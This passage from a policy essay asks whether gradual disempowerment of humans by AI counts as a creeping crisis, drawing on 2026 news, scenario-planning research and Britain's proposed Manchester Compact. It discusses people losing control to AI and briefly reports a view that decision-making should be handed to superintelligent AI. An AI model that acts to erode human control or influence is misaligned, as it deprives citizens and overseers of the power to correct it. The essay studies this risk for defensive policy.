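Forbidding AI in the jobs and offices through which people exercise influence would be a blunt remedy, but it would work in principle. Like the closing of Europe's airspace in 2010, it would remove the danger at enormous cost. The ban would last only if most countries adopted it together. Governments in 2010 at least had a rule to avoid all ash, whereas no comparable plan exists for AI.

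The milder remedies, such as shares in AI companies or protected prevention budgets, address parts of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues would object that relieving one system can put more pressure on another. Neither the objection nor the remedies have been tested. Hospitals have seen that isolating carriers slows the spread of resistant bacteria, but nobody has comparable experience with these measures.

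### Urgent, but about something else

Gradual disempowerment is clearly not a crisis under the TransCrisis rule because there is no widely shared sense of urgency about it, although AI in general received much attention in November 2026.

Burnham, Britain's head of government, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. But Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which would be a fairly sudden loss of control over machines. A country could prevent that and still let its institutions gradually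 become less responsive to its citizens.

A public dispute a few days earlier was more directly relevant. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

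That distinction makes sense for any single task, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it will hold, because people may delegate one task after another until little is left for them to decide. The dispute is therefore good evidence that company leaders and journalists are paying attention to human control, but only weak evidence of alarm about its gradual loss. It was also mostly among people who build AI or write about it.

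Gradual disempowerment comes closer to meeting the definition of a creeping crisis, because that definition requires varying attention rather than urgency. It also meets most of the other conditions: it threatens widely shared values, would develop over time and space, and has had no adequate response. Creeping crises are also described as new and surrounded by uncertainty, which fits gradual disempowerment better than it fits climate change.

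Precursor events are harder to identify. The "Sydney" chatbot, the missing junior jobs and the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted might all qualify. But an event is a precursor only if the larger threat follows, so calling them precursors assumes that it will, which is not yet established. The definition also depends on how much damage a threat could do. Researchers can count deaths from antibiotic resistance, but nobody has an agreed measure for gradual disempowerment, so one can say only that it would be a creeping crisis if it is real.

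The choice of definition therefore affects when a government would act. A government that follows the TransCrisis rule would wait for shared urgency, while one that follows the creeping-crisis definition would start to investigate now. However, early warnings about a threat that nobody can measure could easily add to the "crying wolf" dynamic that Floridi attributes to repeated, very urgent statements about AI.

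### When the responders change too

In each of the four past crises, the institutions that had to respond were mostly separate from what was going wrong. Volcanic ash did not impair transport ministers, and although COVID-19 made some politicians ill and closed their offices, it did not change the purpose of government. The clearest partial exception is Louisiana after Hurricane Gustav, where the crisis centre was in the disaster area, but officials there still wanted the electricity restored as much as everyone else did.

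Gradual disempowerment would change the state and public opinion themselves. A government would need citizens' taxes less, and it could lose the staff who knew how to do the work without AI. Ministers could also depend on AI for advice about whether they depended on it too much.

A creeping crisis becomes a full-blown one only when citizens, journalists, policymakers and politicians demand action. These groups all belong to culture or the state, two of the three systems in which people would be losing influence. Antibiotic resistance has met with indifference for decades, but unlike gradual disempowerment, it does not reduce people's influence over news coverage.

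The usual warning signs might also fail. In the TransCrisis framework, Boin and colleagues treat a crisis as a sign that an institution is rapidly losing legitimacy, and suggest looking for changes in court rulings, media coverage and parliamentary involvement. But an AI-run benefits office that answered in seconds and made few mistakes could be more popular than the old one, so its legitimacy would rise even as citizens lost influence over it. The framework also lists a "conceptual" barrier to managing a crisis, which is the difficulty leaders and the public have in grasping what the problem is and who should deal with it. In most crises that barrier falls as people learn more, but it might rise during gradual disempowerment.

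Timing therefore matters more than it did for antibiotic resistance. In a made-up example, public alarm starts at 20 out of 100, rises by 5 a year, and prompts a government to act when it reaches 60, which takes eight years. The government's ability to act without AI starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year. It becomes too weak once it drops below 50, which happens after five years, three years before the alarm prompts action. If the ability had stayed at 100, as it roughly does with antibiotic resistance, action after eight years would have been slow but still possible.

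AI could also strengthen responders, which would slow or reverse the second process. A small regulator might use it to read every contract in an industry, and a union might use it to find out what employers are planning. Burnham's government is already paying for AI-powered cyber defences. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Most of the people who would have to respond can still do so.

If public alarm is a sign of danger and public calm is a sign that AI has already dulled people's judgement, then no public reaction could count against the theory of gradual disempowerment. Calm is weak evidence either way, and only measures that do not depend on how people feel, such as who can reverse an automated decision and how often they do, could distinguish a society that is losing control from one that is content with a useful technology.

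### Plans that wait for an event

Governments and researchers are preparing for AI emergencies, mostly sudden ones. Mengesha and colleagues propose the most systematic method, in which planners write many different scenarios and identify which government capabilities would help in most of them, rather than predict which disaster is most likely. Military and disaster planners already work this way.

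Their library has 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks. They chose scenarios that differ from one another, for example in whether someone intended the harm. They warn that an older American set produced a skewed list of capabilities because 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism. For each pairing of a scenario with a capability, a rater asks whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could deploy it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

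In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out as useful under almost every decision rule. Existing institutions coped worst with loss of control and concentration of power, the two classes nearest to gradual disempowerment. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking just one of them could make the response fail. Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these results as tentative, given so few ratings. Their advice to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance takes few resources to follow and does not depend on the exact numbers.

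The method could include slow scenarios, since its categories allow for diffuse and intangible harm. But the team preferred scenarios with clear triggers, and they deliberately left out guidance on when a government should act. For one scenario about concentrated power, they found no indispensable capability. The team suggests that either the list of capabilities has a gap or emergency response cannot solve the problem. The method might well identify no indispensable capability for gradual disempowerment either.

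Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments will probably wait for a disaster before they act. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China blocks binding agreements on the most advanced AI, and that only a crisis would make inaction untenable. They therefore recommend that governments draft treaties now, in modules that they can adopt quickly, and agree on "red lines". They also recommend giving AI security institutes formal emergency powers, with triggers set in advance and democratic checks on their use.

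The past crises partly support this. Financial regulators built the Financial Stability Board after 2008, and ministers agreed on zones for volcanic ash less than a week after the skies emptied. The Pandemic Agreement suggests that the opportunity may close, because governments still have not finished its annex, and having the text ready beforehand would have helped. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues' examples of an AI crisis are frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons and failures that reveal how little control people have. They also mention AI that weakens institutions over time, but a treaty that waits for a shock would not help with that unless a shock came. British farmers cut their use of antibiotics by more than half without an emergency, so foresight sometimes works on a narrower problem.

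Britain is trying to get agreement before a disaster. It wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

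Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government puts an international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight. That order makes sense if companies would move to escape British rules, but it also lets other countries delay Britain's own law by failing to agree.

All four guardrails concern AI systems and the companies that make them. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems do exactly what each customer asks, are used for medicine, and are overseen by independent experts. The compact could still help if negotiators interpret its principles broadly. Openness about risks could include publishing regular figures on how many decisions organisations delegate to AI, and the ability to step in could include keeping enough people trained to do so.

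Burnham's announcement also shows how much easier it is to respond to an event than to a gradual change. A cyber attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and officials suspected the attackers had used AI. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, a review of lessons for other departments and a check of defences across government. The figures on missing white-collar jobs appeared the same month and might matter more, but no such review followed them.

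Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, explain why neither risk managers nor crisis managers deal with creeping threats. Risk managers handle dangers they can define and assign a probability to, and crisis managers handle dangers that have become urgent. A creeping threat is too uncertain for the first group and not urgent enough for the second. For example, Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Britain also classes AI as a chronic risk, like antibiotic resistance. Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, in *The challenges experts face during creeping crises*, observe that policy research has also mostly studied urgent threats with a clear event that focuses attention.

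Plans that wait for such an event would probably be triggered eventually by a different one. A serious cyber attack or a failure at a large AI provider could occur while influence was slowly shifting, and ministers would apply their plans to that. They might go on to examine the wider problem, or they might restore the service, declare success and depend on the provider more than before.

Boin and Lodge propose a new kind of organisation, with its own resources, to watch slow threats and decide when one has become a crisis. For gradual disempowerment, the organisation could start with triggers that do not need an emergency. A government might agree now to hold a public review if labour's share of income fell by a set amount over five years, or if a ministry could no longer carry out an essential task without its AI supplier. Such triggers would sometimes raise false alarms. The fall in labour's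 share after 2000, for example, would have led to a review that found other causes, but a review is much less disruptive than closing an airspace.
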